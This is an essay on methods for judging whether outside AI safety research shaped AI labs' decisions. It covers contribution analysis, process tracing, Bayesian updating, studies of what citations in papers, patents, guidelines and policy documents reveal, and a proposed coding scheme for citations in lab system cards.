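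The objection is most convincing when a technique has obvious commercial value and several teams were already close to it. It is much less convincing for safeguards that cost money or irritate users, so a lab's adopting one after reading a paper is better evidence of influence. To judge what would have happened without the research, evaluators can ask whether the lab had started its own project before it saw the paper, and how long it took to adopt similar techniques that no outsider had studied. They can also check what other work was under way in the field when the research began, which Greenhalgh and colleagues suggest as a clue to the counterfactual.

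### Contribution analysis

Mayne introduced contribution analysis in 1999. According to Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, it began as a practical way to make sense of data that programmes already collected. He later developed it for complex programmes, where he thought it was often impractical or impossible to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The method tests a theory of change, which is an account of each step by which an action was supposed to lead to a result, and of the conditions each step needed. Befani and Mayne list six steps, which would look like this for the language paper:

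1. State the question. Did the paper contribute to the lab's decision to test in forty languages, and how confident does the evaluator need to be?
2. Write down the theory of change. A safety researcher at the lab reads the paper, reproduces the failure, and convinces the manager who decides what to test. The manager finds money for translators. List the other possible influences too, such as customer complaints.
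3. Collect the evidence that already exists, such as system cards, talks and job advertisements for translators.
4. Assemble the case so far and look for its weakest link. Perhaps there is good evidence that the lab reproduced the failure but none that the manager heard about it.
5. Gather new evidence on that link, for example by interviewing the manager.
6. Revise the account, and return to the previous step if it is still weak.

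Befani and Mayne consider it reasonable to infer a contribution if four conditions hold: the theory was plausible, people carried out the activities it describes, the expected steps occurred, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences. The main benefit is that evaluators have to make specific claims that could easily turn out to be false, such as "the manager heard about the failure before approving the budget", instead of claims that are hard to refute, such as "the paper was influential".

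The method also guards against relying too much on testimony. *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2019) argues that stakeholders' opinions about whether a programme contributed are not central to the claim that it did. A lab employee can be a good source on who read the paper and when, but may have no special insight into what the lab would have done without it.

Contribution analysis is weakest on that last question. *A refined method for theory-based evaluation of the societal impacts of research* (Belcher, Davel and Claus, 2020) points out that contribution analysis tests rival explanations but doesn't account for what would have happened without the research. Mayne's 2019 article also gives outside causes only a limited role in reaching a contribution claim. This makes sense if the aim is to show that the paper was one cause, since evidence that customers complained doesn't show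 that the paper did nothing. But if the aim is to estimate what the paper changed, the complaints are crucial, because they might have led the lab to act in July without the paper.

Nielsen and Lemire reviewed 53 publications on the method and found that clients kept asking how much a programme had contributed, a question the method isn't well suited to answer. Mayne and others experimented with scoring the relative importance of different causes. The reviewers also found that the method takes a lot of work. Two experienced practitioners warned that they couldn't promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. The method has no agreed quality standards yet, and some evaluations may follow it in name only.

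### Process tracing

Contribution analysis doesn't specify what kind of evidence should convince an evaluator that a step occurred. Process tracing, which political scientists developed to explain single historical events, is more helpful. The researcher works out what traces each explanation should have left and then looks for them. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out four tests, which differ in how much an explanation gains by passing and loses by failing. For the language paper, they might be:

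| Test | Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | Did the lab's staff attend the team's conference talk? | Influence is slightly more likely | Influence is slightly less likely |
| Hoop | Could the lab have known about the findings before it decided on the tests? | Influence remains possible | The paper had no influence |
| Smoking gun | Does a dated internal memo recommend the tests because of the paper? | There is strong evidence of influence | Influence is somewhat less likely |
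| Doubly decisive | Do complete records show that the paper, and nothing else, changed the lab's mind? | The paper explains the change and its rivals don't | The paper was not the sole explanation |

The hoop test is named for the idea that an explanation has to jump through a hoop to stay in the contest, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods. These tests take little effort, so Befani and Mayne run them first to eliminate weak explanations. Publication dates can mislead evaluators, though, because researchers often show a lab their findings before publication. The research could still have influenced a decision the lab made a month before the paper appeared.

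A smoking-gun test is named after a murder suspect found holding a recently fired gun. Passing it is strong evidence, but failing it proves little, because most killers are not caught this way. Doubly decisive evidence would settle the question either way, but BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have it. They are especially unlikely to have it about a company that keeps its deliberations private.

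Strong evidence that the paper caused the change doesn't necessarily count against other explanations. In a 2019 addendum, Collier acknowledged that his original scheme treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, though several can be true together. The memo might show that the paper persuaded the safety team while customer complaints persuaded the finance department. An evaluator should therefore test the complaints as thoroughly as the paper, even after finding strong evidence for the paper.

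### Putting numbers on the evidence

The four tests are points on a scale, and Bayes' theorem makes the scale explicit. Let H be the hypothesis that the paper contributed to the change, and E a piece of evidence. The evaluator starts with a prior, the probability of H before seeing E, and updates it:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E if H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E if H) + P(not H) × P(E if not H)]

In a hoop test, the evidence is very likely to exist if the hypothesis is true, so its absence counts strongly against the hypothesis. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence is very unlikely to exist if the hypothesis is false, so finding it strongly supports the hypothesis.

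Suppose the evaluator starts with a prior of 30%. A citation of the paper in the system card is 60% likely if the paper contributed and 30% likely if it didn't. The evaluator would find a dated internal memo crediting the paper in 40% of cases where it contributed and 2% of cases where it didn't. All of these numbers are invented. It helps to imagine 1,000 similar cases, in 300 of which the paper contributed:

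| Finding | Cases where the paper contributed (of 300) | Cases where it did not (of 700) | Updated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A citation | 180 | 210 | 180 ÷ 390 = 46% |
| A memo | 120 | 14 | 120 ÷ 134 = about 90% |
| No memo | 180 | 686 | 180 ÷ 866 = about 21% |

Each row shows a separate update from the 30% prior. An evaluator who found both a citation and a memo shouldn't simply apply one update after the other, because the same employee may have written both, in which case the citation adds little evidence.

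The citation raises the probability only modestly because labs often cite papers that didn't influence them. The memo is strong evidence because it would rarely exist if the paper hadn't influenced the decision. Failing to find a memo lowers the probability only from 30% to 21%, since most decisions that a paper influenced would leave no such memo. This drop assumes that the evaluator could search the lab's files. An outsider without access would find no memo whether or not the paper had influenced the decision, so the estimate should stay at 30%.

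By the same reasoning, a lab's public thanks to outside researchers are weak evidence. Befani and Mayne give the example of someone with a stake in a project who judges it a success. That person would probably say so whether or not the project had worked, so the praise barely changes the odds that it did. A lab gains goodwill by crediting outsiders, so it might credit them even if its own staff had already found the problem.

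Even if there is a 90% probability that the paper contributed, estimating its effect requires a further judgement about what the lab would have done otherwise. The 90% doesn't mean that the paper produced 90% of the change, or that the lab would have done nothing without it. If the paper brought the tests forward by six months in the cases where it contributed, and had no effect in the others, the expected effect is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 months.

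The method's main weakness is that the likelihoods are judgements. Nobody has a database of lab decisions with known causes from which to calculate that 2% of uninfluential papers are cited in a memo. An employee who already wants the tests might cite the paper in a memo only because it helps her case, which would be symbolic use inside the company. If that happens often enough to raise the 2% to 10%, finding the memo gives a probability of 63% instead of 90%. With the original likelihoods but a prior of 10%, the memo raises the probability to only 69%.

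Evaluators also tend to underestimate the likelihood of the evidence under "not H", because they have to think of every other way the evidence could have arisen. If a regulator had privately asked the lab for language tests, staff might have cited the paper in a memo whose real purpose was to satisfy the regulator. An evaluator who didn't know about the request would treat the memo as stronger evidence for H than it is.

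Itad's *Bayesian confidence updating* recommends fixing the likelihoods before collecting evidence, so that evaluators can't adjust them to suit the conclusion they prefer. This prevents one kind of bias, but it doesn't make a poor guess accurate. It is safer to have several people estimate the likelihoods independently and to report the range of results. If reasonable estimates put the probability anywhere between 60% and 90%, publishing only the 90% figure would overstate the precision. A better check would be to apply the method to many past decisions whose causes are known and see whether the cases rated at 90% are right about nine times in ten. Labs would first have to explain far more of their decisions than they do now.

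## What a citation shows about influence

Citation analysis assumes that if A cites B, then B influenced A. But A may cite B without having been influenced by it, or may have been influenced by B without citing it.

It helps to measure the two failures separately:

Reliability = influential works cited ÷ all works cited

Completeness = influential works cited ÷ all influential works

Suppose a lab's staff drew heavily on 20 papers while building a model, and the system card cites 40 papers, including only 5 of those 20. The citations' reliability, the share of cited papers that staff drew on heavily, is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. Their completeness, the share of heavily used papers that were cited, is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Someone who measured influence by counting citations would credit 35 papers that staff didn't draw on heavily and miss 15 that they did.

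### What authors report about their own references

The largest test of reliability comes from Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*. In early 2018 they emailed 63,049 researchers who had published a paper in 2015, and asked each about two works in that paper's reference list. They got usable answers from 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in 15 fields, from oncology to linguistics. The main question was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in the paper. Authors answered on a five-point scale:

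| Rating | Influence | What the survey meant by it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Very minor | The paper would have been very similar without the reference |
| 2 | Minor | It influenced a small part, such as a sentence in the discussion |
| 3 | Moderate | It influenced an important part, such as an additional analysis |
| 4 | Major | It influenced a core part, such as the choice of theory or method |
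| 5 | Very major | It motivated the entire project |

Excluding self-citations, 54% of the references were rated 1 or 2. Only 17.6% were rated 4 or 5, which the researchers treat as major influence.

References to highly cited papers were more likely to mark major influence. The researchers compared references rated by the same author, so that strict and generous raters wouldn't distort the result. They estimated the probability of major influence at 6.2% for a reference to a paper with one citation, 15.6% for a paper with 1,000 and 20.6% for a paper with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in citations multiplied the odds by about 1.4. Raw citation counts therefore understate the gap in influence between the most cited papers and the rest.

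That pattern is of little use for judging a single citation, though. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports in its appendix a correlation of only about 0.05 between a reference's citation count (on a logarithmic scale) and its reported influence. The correlation between influence and how well the citing author knew the reference is 0.57. An evaluator would learn far more by asking whether someone at a lab can describe a paper's methods than by looking up its citation count.

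The survey also included an experiment in which a randomly chosen 15% of authors saw how often other researchers had cited the reference and how it ranked in its field. All the authors then rated the reference's quality as a percentile, with 50 for a typical paper. Seeing these numbers lowered overall quality ratings by about three points for works in the bottom half of the citation ranking, but made almost no difference for works in the top half. The authors had already cited these works, and many probably knew roughly how prominent they were, so the effect could be larger on someone seeing a paper for the first time.

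Teplitskiy and colleagues think that researchers read a paper more superficially if they have a low opinion of it, and so learn less from it. The data fit this explanation, but the experiment tested only the first step, whether citation counts affect opinions of a paper's quality. It couldn't have changed how much a reference had actually influenced a paper published three years before. The influence that authors reported didn't measurably change, which is some reassurance that they weren't exaggerating how much prestigious work had influenced them. If the explanation is right, new safety research is at a disadvantage, because it has few citations however good it is.

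The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and only 15% of the people emailed reached the last page. None of the 15 fields was computer science.

A smaller study fills part of that gap. In *Measuring academic influence*, Zhu, Turney and colleagues (2015) recruited 40 researchers, 30 of them computer scientists, through a blog post. (This is not the Zhu who compared safety frameworks.) The volunteers supplied 100 of their own papers and picked the references that had inspired or strongly influenced each paper's core ideas. They chose 322 of 3,143 references, or 10.3%, about three per paper.

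The figure is lower than 17.6% partly because the standard was stricter. Volunteers had to identify references "without which the work would not have been possible". They also read on the form that most papers depend on one to four essential references, and their average of 3.2 is within that range. The instructions may have produced some of the agreement, so the study is weak evidence for the exact rate.

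Zhu and colleagues tested dozens of features that might distinguish influential references from the rest, including where the citation appeared and whether the words around it were positive. The best single predictor of influence was how many times the text mentioned the reference. Authors may cite a paper once because everyone in the field does, but they have less reason to keep returning to it. Zhu and colleagues also describe an extreme case of citing from habit, in which more than 300 papers cite an article by the computer scientist Gerard Salton that doesn't exist. Somebody had accidentally merged the details of two real articles, and later authors evidently copied the reference without looking for the article.

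An evaluator could give more weight to a paper that a system card discusses in several places than to one it cites in a long string of references. The weights from academic papers probably won't carry over exactly, but counting mentions takes almost no work.

### Influence without a citation

Both surveys started from reference lists, so neither could detect uncited influences. Finding those requires starting from a paper's content and tracing where it came from. M.H. and B.R. MacRoberts have been doing this since the 1980s. In *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), they found that very little of the influence on a set of papers appeared in the bibliographies.

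In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) later reached a similar result for biogeography, the study of where species live. Authors left most of the influences on their articles uncited. They consistently cited some types of influential article and neglected others, and they made extensive use of work that hardly anyone cites. Counting more articles wouldn't correct this, because the same kinds of work would be undercounted each time.

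The apparent size of the gap depends on what counts as an influence. A record of where a plant grows may be essential to a biogeographer without changing how she thinks, and she might not rate it highly on the five-point scale. Biogeography is also very different from AI. The two studies are good evidence that completeness can be very low, but they can't supply a figure for labs. The objection deserves more attention than it has had. In *The mismeasure of science*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2018) complain that other researchers have noted their criticisms without answering them, mainly because people want an easy quantitative method.

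Conceptual influence, as in the earlier example of the disguised tests, seems especially likely to go uncited, because people have little reason to cite an idea once it has become standard practice. Citation counts may therefore miss more of an idea's influence as the idea becomes more widely accepted.

Low completeness also affects the Bayesian calculation in the previous section, which assumed that a system card would cite 60% of the papers that contributed to a change and 30% of those that didn't. The surveys provide no check on the 60% figure, because they measure how often a cited work was influential, not how often an influential work is cited. Suppose the true figures are 20% and 10%. Finding a citation would still raise the probability of a contribution from 30% to 46%, because a citation is still twice as likely if the paper contributed. But finding no citation would lower the probability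 only to 28%, compared with 20% under the original assumptions. If labs seldom cite what they use, an evaluator can conclude almost nothing from a missing citation.

### Patent citations and the people behind them

Academics and companies gain different things by citing. The closest well-studied commercial equivalent to an academic citation is the patent citation. A patent cites earlier inventions that it builds on or resembles, and economists have long used patent citations to trace how knowledge moves between organisations. Two studies compared these citations with what inventors and firms reported.

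Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, surveyed inventors of American patents granted in 1993. They asked each inventor about three earlier patents, describing all three as cited by the inventor's patent. Two were cited, and the third was a placebo, an uncited patent of the same age and technology class as one of the others. Without the placebo, the answers would be hard to interpret, since an inventor might claim some familiarity with any patent in her field. The researchers also surveyed inventors of the cited patents, and received 166 responses from citing inventors and 214 from cited inventors.

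Citations did carry information. On an index of knowledge flow from 0 to 8, cited patents averaged 2.2 and placebos 0.5. Inventors gave more than 80% of the placebos the lowest possible rating for familiarity. But about half of the citations were indistinguishable from placebos on the index, and the answers about timing help to explain why:

| When the inventor learned of the cited invention | Share of citations |
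| --- | --- |
| Before or during work on her own invention | About 38% |
| After essentially finishing it | About a third |
| Not until the survey arrived | A little under a third |

Many inventors discovered the earlier patent only while applying for their own, too late for it to have helped them develop their invention. Patent lawyers and examiners had also added citations that the inventors knew nothing about. Some citations were used to lend credibility, which comes close to symbolic use. One inventor said the other patents "gave credibility to our idea" among people who weren't closely involved.

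Jaffe and colleagues found that citations reflected less knowledge flow in electronics, computing and communications than in chemicals and drugs. Either computing inventors learned less from each other's patents, or citations in that field were a worse record of what they learned. Both possibilities are reasons for caution when using citations to study AI companies.

Citing and cited inventors also gave different accounts of the same citations. Inventors of the cited patents put the likelihood that the later inventors had known of or relied on their work at 3.2 out of 5 on average, while the later inventors rated their own familiarity with it at 2.5. The questions weren't identical, and the researchers had expected a gap because admitting a debt makes an invention look less original. But even within matched pairs, the correlation between the two inventors' answers was only about 0.25. A safety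 researcher could therefore sincerely believe that a lab used her paper while a lab employee sincerely denies it.

Jaffe and colleagues concluded that patent citations are a noisy signal, but good enough for comparing whole regions or types of organisation. If the errors are random, they tend to cancel out over thousands of citations.

That defence fails if the errors lean in one direction. Roach and Cohen (2013) investigated this possibility in *Lens or Prism?* by matching firms' patents to survey data from the same firms' research and development labs. They asked how well the citations captured what the firms had learned from public research, such as work at universities and government institutes. Citations reflected knowledge that firms got from published documents, but missed much of what they got privately or under contract, and much of what they used in their own basic research. Firms'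 patenting and citing strategies distorted the record further. Someone relying on patent citations could therefore substantially underestimate how much public research helps firms innovate.

The best evidence of outside influence on AI labs also comes from the private and contractual channels. CAISI's testers reported the security holes in ChatGPT Agent directly to OpenAI, so they didn't need to publish a paper that others could cite. Ranking outside groups by citations could easily place CAISI below a university team whose widely cited paper OpenAI had never acted on.

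Roach and Cohen found that firms' references to journal articles and other non-patent documents reflected their use of public research better than their references to patents did. System cards mostly cite papers and reports, so their citations may avoid some of the problems with patent citations.

### Forty references in a system card

Suppose a system card has 40 references, and that the academic rates apply to it. About 22 of the references would have had little or no influence on the lab's choices. The number with major influence depends on which estimate one uses:

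| Estimate | Rate | Expected number out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues' model, works with one citation | 6.2% | About 2 |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues' model, works with 1,000 citations | 15.6% | About 6 |
| Zhu and colleagues' volunteers | 10.3% | About 4 |
| All references in Teplitskiy and colleagues' survey | 17.6% | About 7 |

The model implies that 2 to 6 of the 40 would have shaped something important, and the survey's raw share implies about 7. They differ because the model estimates the probability for an author and a reference with given characteristics, and these estimates needn't average to the raw share. Either way, most of the 40 would have had no important influence, and the calculation doesn't identify the ones that did.

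The rate is probably lower for system cards, because a lab finishes a card after it has trained the model and made most of its decisions about testing and safeguards. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked authors when they had first come across each reference. Works that authors found while drafting the manuscript scored about one point lower for influence on the five-point scale than works they knew before starting the project. If an employee looks for supporting literature while writing the card, those references will resemble the works found during drafting.

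The company may also cite respected outsiders to look responsible and leave out a paper that exposed an embarrassing flaw, even if that paper was the reason for a new safeguard. According to a former employee, policy and legal staff review OpenAI's publications. They could add references that the engineers never read, as patent lawyers do, or remove some that the engineers relied on. An academic paper usually has to get past referees who may notice a missing source, but a system card doesn't.

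However, some references in a card are much more reliable signs of real use than the average academic citation. If a card reports the model's score on an outside team's test, the lab must have run that test or had someone run it. The lab might otherwise have used a similar test, or the result might not have affected any decision. But an evaluator should still separate these references from those in the background discussion before applying any rate.

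The placebo survey could replace the borrowed rates with measured ones. An evaluator could give the people who trained and tested a model a list of papers, half of them cited in its system card and half uncited but similar in age and topic. The staff wouldn't be told which were which, though they might remember the card. For each paper, they would report how well they knew it, when they first heard of it and what they did differently as a result. Their answers about the cited papers would give an estimate of how reliably a citation indicates influence. Any uncited paper that they already knew well when they made a relevant decision may have influenced them in a way that citation counts miss.

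## Citations in guidelines, policy documents, patents and lab documents

To find out whether people outside academia use research, evaluators have looked for citations in documents that doctors, officials, inventors and companies write. These documents are closer to decisions than journal articles are, but their references also have gaps, many of which appear in system cards too.

### Clinical guidelines

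A clinical guideline advises doctors on how to treat a condition, so a study it cites is closer to affecting patient care than one that only other researchers cite. Grant, Cottrell and colleagues (2000), in *Evaluating “payback” on biomedical research from papers cited in clinical guidelines*, collected the references in 15 British guidelines on conditions such as asthma, dementia and back pain. They found 1,761 of the 2,501 references in research journals.

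The median paper was eight years old when the guideline cited it. About a quarter came from Britain, which produces about 10% of the world's biomedical research. *The impact of cancer research* (Lewison and Sullivan, 2008) found a similar pattern in 43 British cancer guidelines, which cited British papers nearly three times as often as expected. Grant and colleagues doubted that the guideline writers in their own study had overlooked foreign evidence, because a health service body had checked how they selected evidence. British studies may be more relevant to British doctors. Similarly, a lab that mostly cites its own research may be ignoring outsiders, or its staff may be the only people who have studied its models closely.

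Only four of the papers came from basic research journals. Grant and colleagues looked for indirect contributions by sampling 5% of the papers, looking up what those papers cited, and repeating the process. By the fourth generation of papers, the share from basic journals had risen from 0.2% to 8%, still well below their 25% share of British biomedicine. (They also used these generations to estimate that basic research takes about 17 years to reach practice.) Perhaps basic research contributes less to medicine than people assume, or doctors absorb it through their training, which leaves no references.

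Iain Chalmers, who directed a centre for systematic reviews, raised a related problem in *Evaluating “payback” on biomedical research* (2000). He argued that guidelines should rest on systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. An evaluator could then check whether a review included a study and how much the study added to it. Grant and colleagues replied that only 68 of the references (2.7%) had titles indicating a systematic review or meta-analysis. The objection still matters for system cards, because a card may cite a benchmark without citing any of the papers that made it possible.

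Grant and colleagues also couldn't estimate a study's chance of being used, because they knew which papers the guidelines cited but not how many relevant papers were left uncited.

Some guidelines don't have usable reference lists. Glover, Buxton and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, started with 31 guidelines. Five had no reference list, one cited no journal papers, and software couldn't extract the references from another three, which left 22. Guthrie, Cochrane and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the contribution of UK public health research to clinical guidelines*, studied 62 public health guidelines from NICE, the body that issues national guidance in England. Many listed few or none of their sources, which were in separate evidence summaries, so the researchers had to collect those summaries too.

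Guthrie and colleagues then interviewed eleven public health officials and academics about whether practice follows the guidelines. Often it doesn't, because budgets, legal duties and geography vary between areas. One official said that a sexual health worker in a rural area may have to travel five times as far as one in central London. A citation in a guideline therefore shows that research reached the advice, but not that anyone followed it. Likewise, a citation in a lab's safety framework doesn't show that the lab follows the framework.

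### Policy documents

Guideline studies cover a few dozen documents and usually involve a lot of manual work. Overton, a commercial database launched in 2019, covers millions of documents from governments, think tanks and international organisations. Its software scans each document for text that looks like a reference and extracts details such as the title, source and year. It then searches for those details in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, and records the work's digital identifier (DOI) if it finds a match.

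Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed about 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Only 7.7% had any scholarly reference that the software could find, and the share varied widely by source:

| Source | Share of all documents | Share of these with a scholarly reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
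| International organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Others, mainly repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% |

A think tank is therefore more likely than a ministry to cite the research it uses. Officials may rarely consult research, or may consult it without citing it. Overton also misses some references. Its method works best on Western reference styles and works with DOIs, so it finds relatively few in Chinese and Japanese documents, many of which come from local governments and may cite local literature. English-language documents make up 67% of the database but contain 83% of the scholarly references.

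These gaps would make it hard to use Overton to find citations of AI safety research in the Chinese rules that govern a lab like Moonshot. Safety researchers also publish many reports only on their organisations' websites, without a DOI. Overton's search for scholarly references would probably miss citations of these reports, even in English policy documents.

Trends in Overton's data can also mislead. In June 2020, about 14.5% of its 2.73 million documents cited research (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024, *Science cited in policy documents*). The share has since roughly halved, but this doesn't show that policymakers lost interest in evidence, because Overton has added many government documents, which seldom cite research. The studies behind the two figures also matched references somewhat differently.

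The 7.7% figure is the share of policy documents that cite any research. Researchers estimating their own chances of being cited need the share of papers that at least one policy document cites, which is lower. Murat and colleagues describe two studies that used Altmetric, a rival service that also tracks news and social media. One found that policy documents had cited 0.32% of 11.3 million papers from 2000 to 2014, and the other found 1.12% of 12.3 million papers from 2012 to 2018. Fang and colleagues used Overton's larger collection and found 3.9% of 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019.

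The rate was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities, but only 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. It was much higher for papers from 2010 (6.5%) than for papers from 2019 (0.8%), which had had little time to be cited. A technical safety paper from last year will therefore usually have no policy citations, and their absence is almost no evidence against its influence.

Few evaluators check the search results by hand. For *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, Tunn, Alderdice and colleagues (2025) searched for citations of 110 papers from a research unit that the British government funds to inform policy on the health of mothers and newborns. One of the researchers read all 188 documents that Overton returned. Fourteen cited the unit's paper only in a list of excluded evidence, for example because it studied the wrong population, but a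 simple count would have treated these citations as influence.

After removing irrelevant hits and merging duplicates, the researchers had 115 documents from Overton, and Altmetric added another 19. Together, they cited 43 of the 110 papers, or 39%. That is far above the usual rate, as one would hope for research commissioned to inform policy. Still, most of the papers had no policy citation that either service found, though other academics had cited 94% of them.

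Reading the documents also showed that many citations only gave background. But one paper estimated that care costs 10% to 70% more for a stillbirth than for a live birth, and analysts used the midpoint, 40%, in their cost-benefit calculations. When a calculation uses a paper's estimate, a reader can see what the research contributed and work out how the result would change without it.

The median policy citation came 183 weeks after publication, or about three and a half years. Covid research was cited sooner because policymakers urgently needed it. At the usual pace, policy citations would appear long after a lab had retired the models concerned. After citing a paper, a government would also still have to get labs to act on it.

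### Patents and code

Patents and software are closer to products than guidelines and policy documents are. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) looked for traces of responsible AI research in both patents and software. Their topics were fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability, which only partly overlap with safety research.

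The researchers started with papers from leading computer science venues and two specialist conferences, then added nearly 58,000 papers that had public code. Limiting the set to 2015–2022 and removing surveys, tutorials and similar papers left 174,705. They compiled 25 keywords, many of them from NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and used a language model to measure how close each abstract was in meaning to each keyword. They kept papers above the 99th percentile of similarity, then dropped those with fewer citations than years since publication. The final sample had 1,747 papers, or 1% of the pool. Its size reflects the cutoff they chose, so it isn't an estimate of the field's size.

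They matched the titles and authors of these papers against the references in American patents to find patent citations. For code, they used links from the website Papers With Code to GitHub, where programmers share software.

| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | Linked to a code repository |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47.4%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (52.6%) |
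| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (41.5%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55.3%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52.2%) |
| Total | 1,747 | 97 (5.6%) | 860 (49.2%) |

The 49% figure for code is inflated because the researchers deliberately added papers with code to the pool. A link to a repository also isn't evidence of adoption. The median paper had one repository, which may just be the code its own authors released.

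Septiandri and colleagues report that papers took about a year to reach a repository. For patents, they report a lag of up to eight years in the abstract and an average of more than eight in the results. The oldest papers date from 2015 and the patent data end in 2022, so neither figure can be a simple average of observed delays. The researchers used survival analysis, which allows for papers that might still be cited in a patent later. Only 5.6% of papers have been cited in any patent so far, so the safest reading is that most responsible-AI papers had not been cited in a patent within eight years, and many may never be.

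Patents would be a poor record of safety practice even with a longer follow-up. Companies patent inventions to stop others from copying them, but many safety practices are decisions, such as delaying a launch or running another test. A patent also makes an invention public, which gives companies a reason not to patent safeguards that attackers could study. Companies don't necessarily use the inventions they do patent. Patents on responsible AI are also hard to find by keyword. For *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) searched American patents for terms such as "responsible AI" and "ethical AI" and got 67 results, of which only 28 were relevant.

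Code is more promising if one looks for reuse instead of links. If a lab's public evaluation code imports a test that a university team wrote, the lab has at least built that test into its tools, and the version history shows when. But labs keep most of their important code private, so this method would work mainly for tools they choose to share.

### Counting what labs publish

A different approach is to count the safety papers that labs write. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, gathered 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Five companies accounted for 383 of them and six American universities for 795. The researchers split the credit for joint work, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half a paper and half the paper's citations.

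Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. Citation counts measure how often other researchers cite a paper, which may have little to do with whether labs use its ideas. One missing paper can also change the totals a lot. The data left out the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised OpenAI's recorded total for all its generative AI research by nearly three-quarters, from 17,709 to about 31,000.

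Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' matched. The researchers conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of products already in use. But companies may neglect those risks in their published research without neglecting them in practice. Only four papers in the whole database dealt with moderation and filtering, yet labs rely heavily on filters, such as the classifiers that OpenAI retrained after the British institute's tests. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, where labs describe some of this work.

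Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a narrower definition and found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and nine about safety evaluations. None was about controlling models that might be working against their developers. The count is now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it monitors its internal coding agents, which is a form of control. Its staff may have started working on such methods after the study period, or worked on them during it without publishing.

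Delaney and colleagues give two more reasons for keeping safety work private. A safety technique may also make models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors, and details of a defence can help attackers. These reasons apply more to some topics than to others, so unpublished work probably has a different mix of topics from published work. An evaluator therefore can't correct for unpublished work by assuming that labs publish the same share of their work on every topic.

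The count also depends on which websites it covers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety work made up a falling share of Anthropic's posts, but a reader pointed out that the count had missed a separate alignment website, where many of the company's safety posts appear exclusively. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from where Anthropic publishes its posts.

Publications can also overstate practice. A lab's researchers may publish a safeguard that its product teams consider too slow or expensive to use.

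### A citation study of system cards and frameworks

System cards and safety frameworks are better places to look for citations, because they describe particular models and rules. Studying their citations could avoid several of the problems above at a reasonable cost.

The corpus should include every card and framework that a fixed set of labs published over, say, two years, along with any risk reports or appendices those documents refer to. A lab that published no card should count as missing data, not as a lab that cited nothing. Cards are frequent and long. Anthropic published five system cards between 7 April and 1 September 2026, covering Claude Mythos Preview; Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Claude Sonnet 5; Claude Opus 5; and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The June card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The September card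 is more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review in the same series.

As with frameworks, researchers should save every version of a card, because labs correct cards after release. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic added a note that CAIS, an outside group, had contributed to one of its evaluations. The day after publishing the April card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of that group's report. These examples also show why the study should cover acknowledgements, links and named contributors as well as formal references.

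Coders would then record where each source came from:

- **Outside:** nobody at the lab wrote it. Work that the lab paid for or commissioned gets a separate flag.
- **In-house:** the lab's employees wrote it as research.
- **Self-citation:** the lab is citing its own earlier card, framework or announcement.

Joint papers could get fractional credit, as in Strauss and colleagues' study. Coders should classify authors by where they worked when they did the research, since some may have joined the lab later. For a sample of the in-house papers, coders should also check which outside work those papers build on, following Grant and colleagues' idea of tracing references back a generation. This would catch some outside research that reached the card through the lab's own staff.

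The next step is to code what each source is doing in the document:

| Role | What the document shows | Evidence that the lab used the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | A result from an outside test or tester | Strong |
| Method | The lab used the technique in training or in a safeguard | Strong |
| Rule | A threshold or requirement is based on the work | Moderate |
| Support | The lab cites the work to back up a claim | Weak |
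| Background | The work appears in a general discussion | Very weak |
| Rejection | The lab explains why it did not use the work | None, but the lab did consider it |

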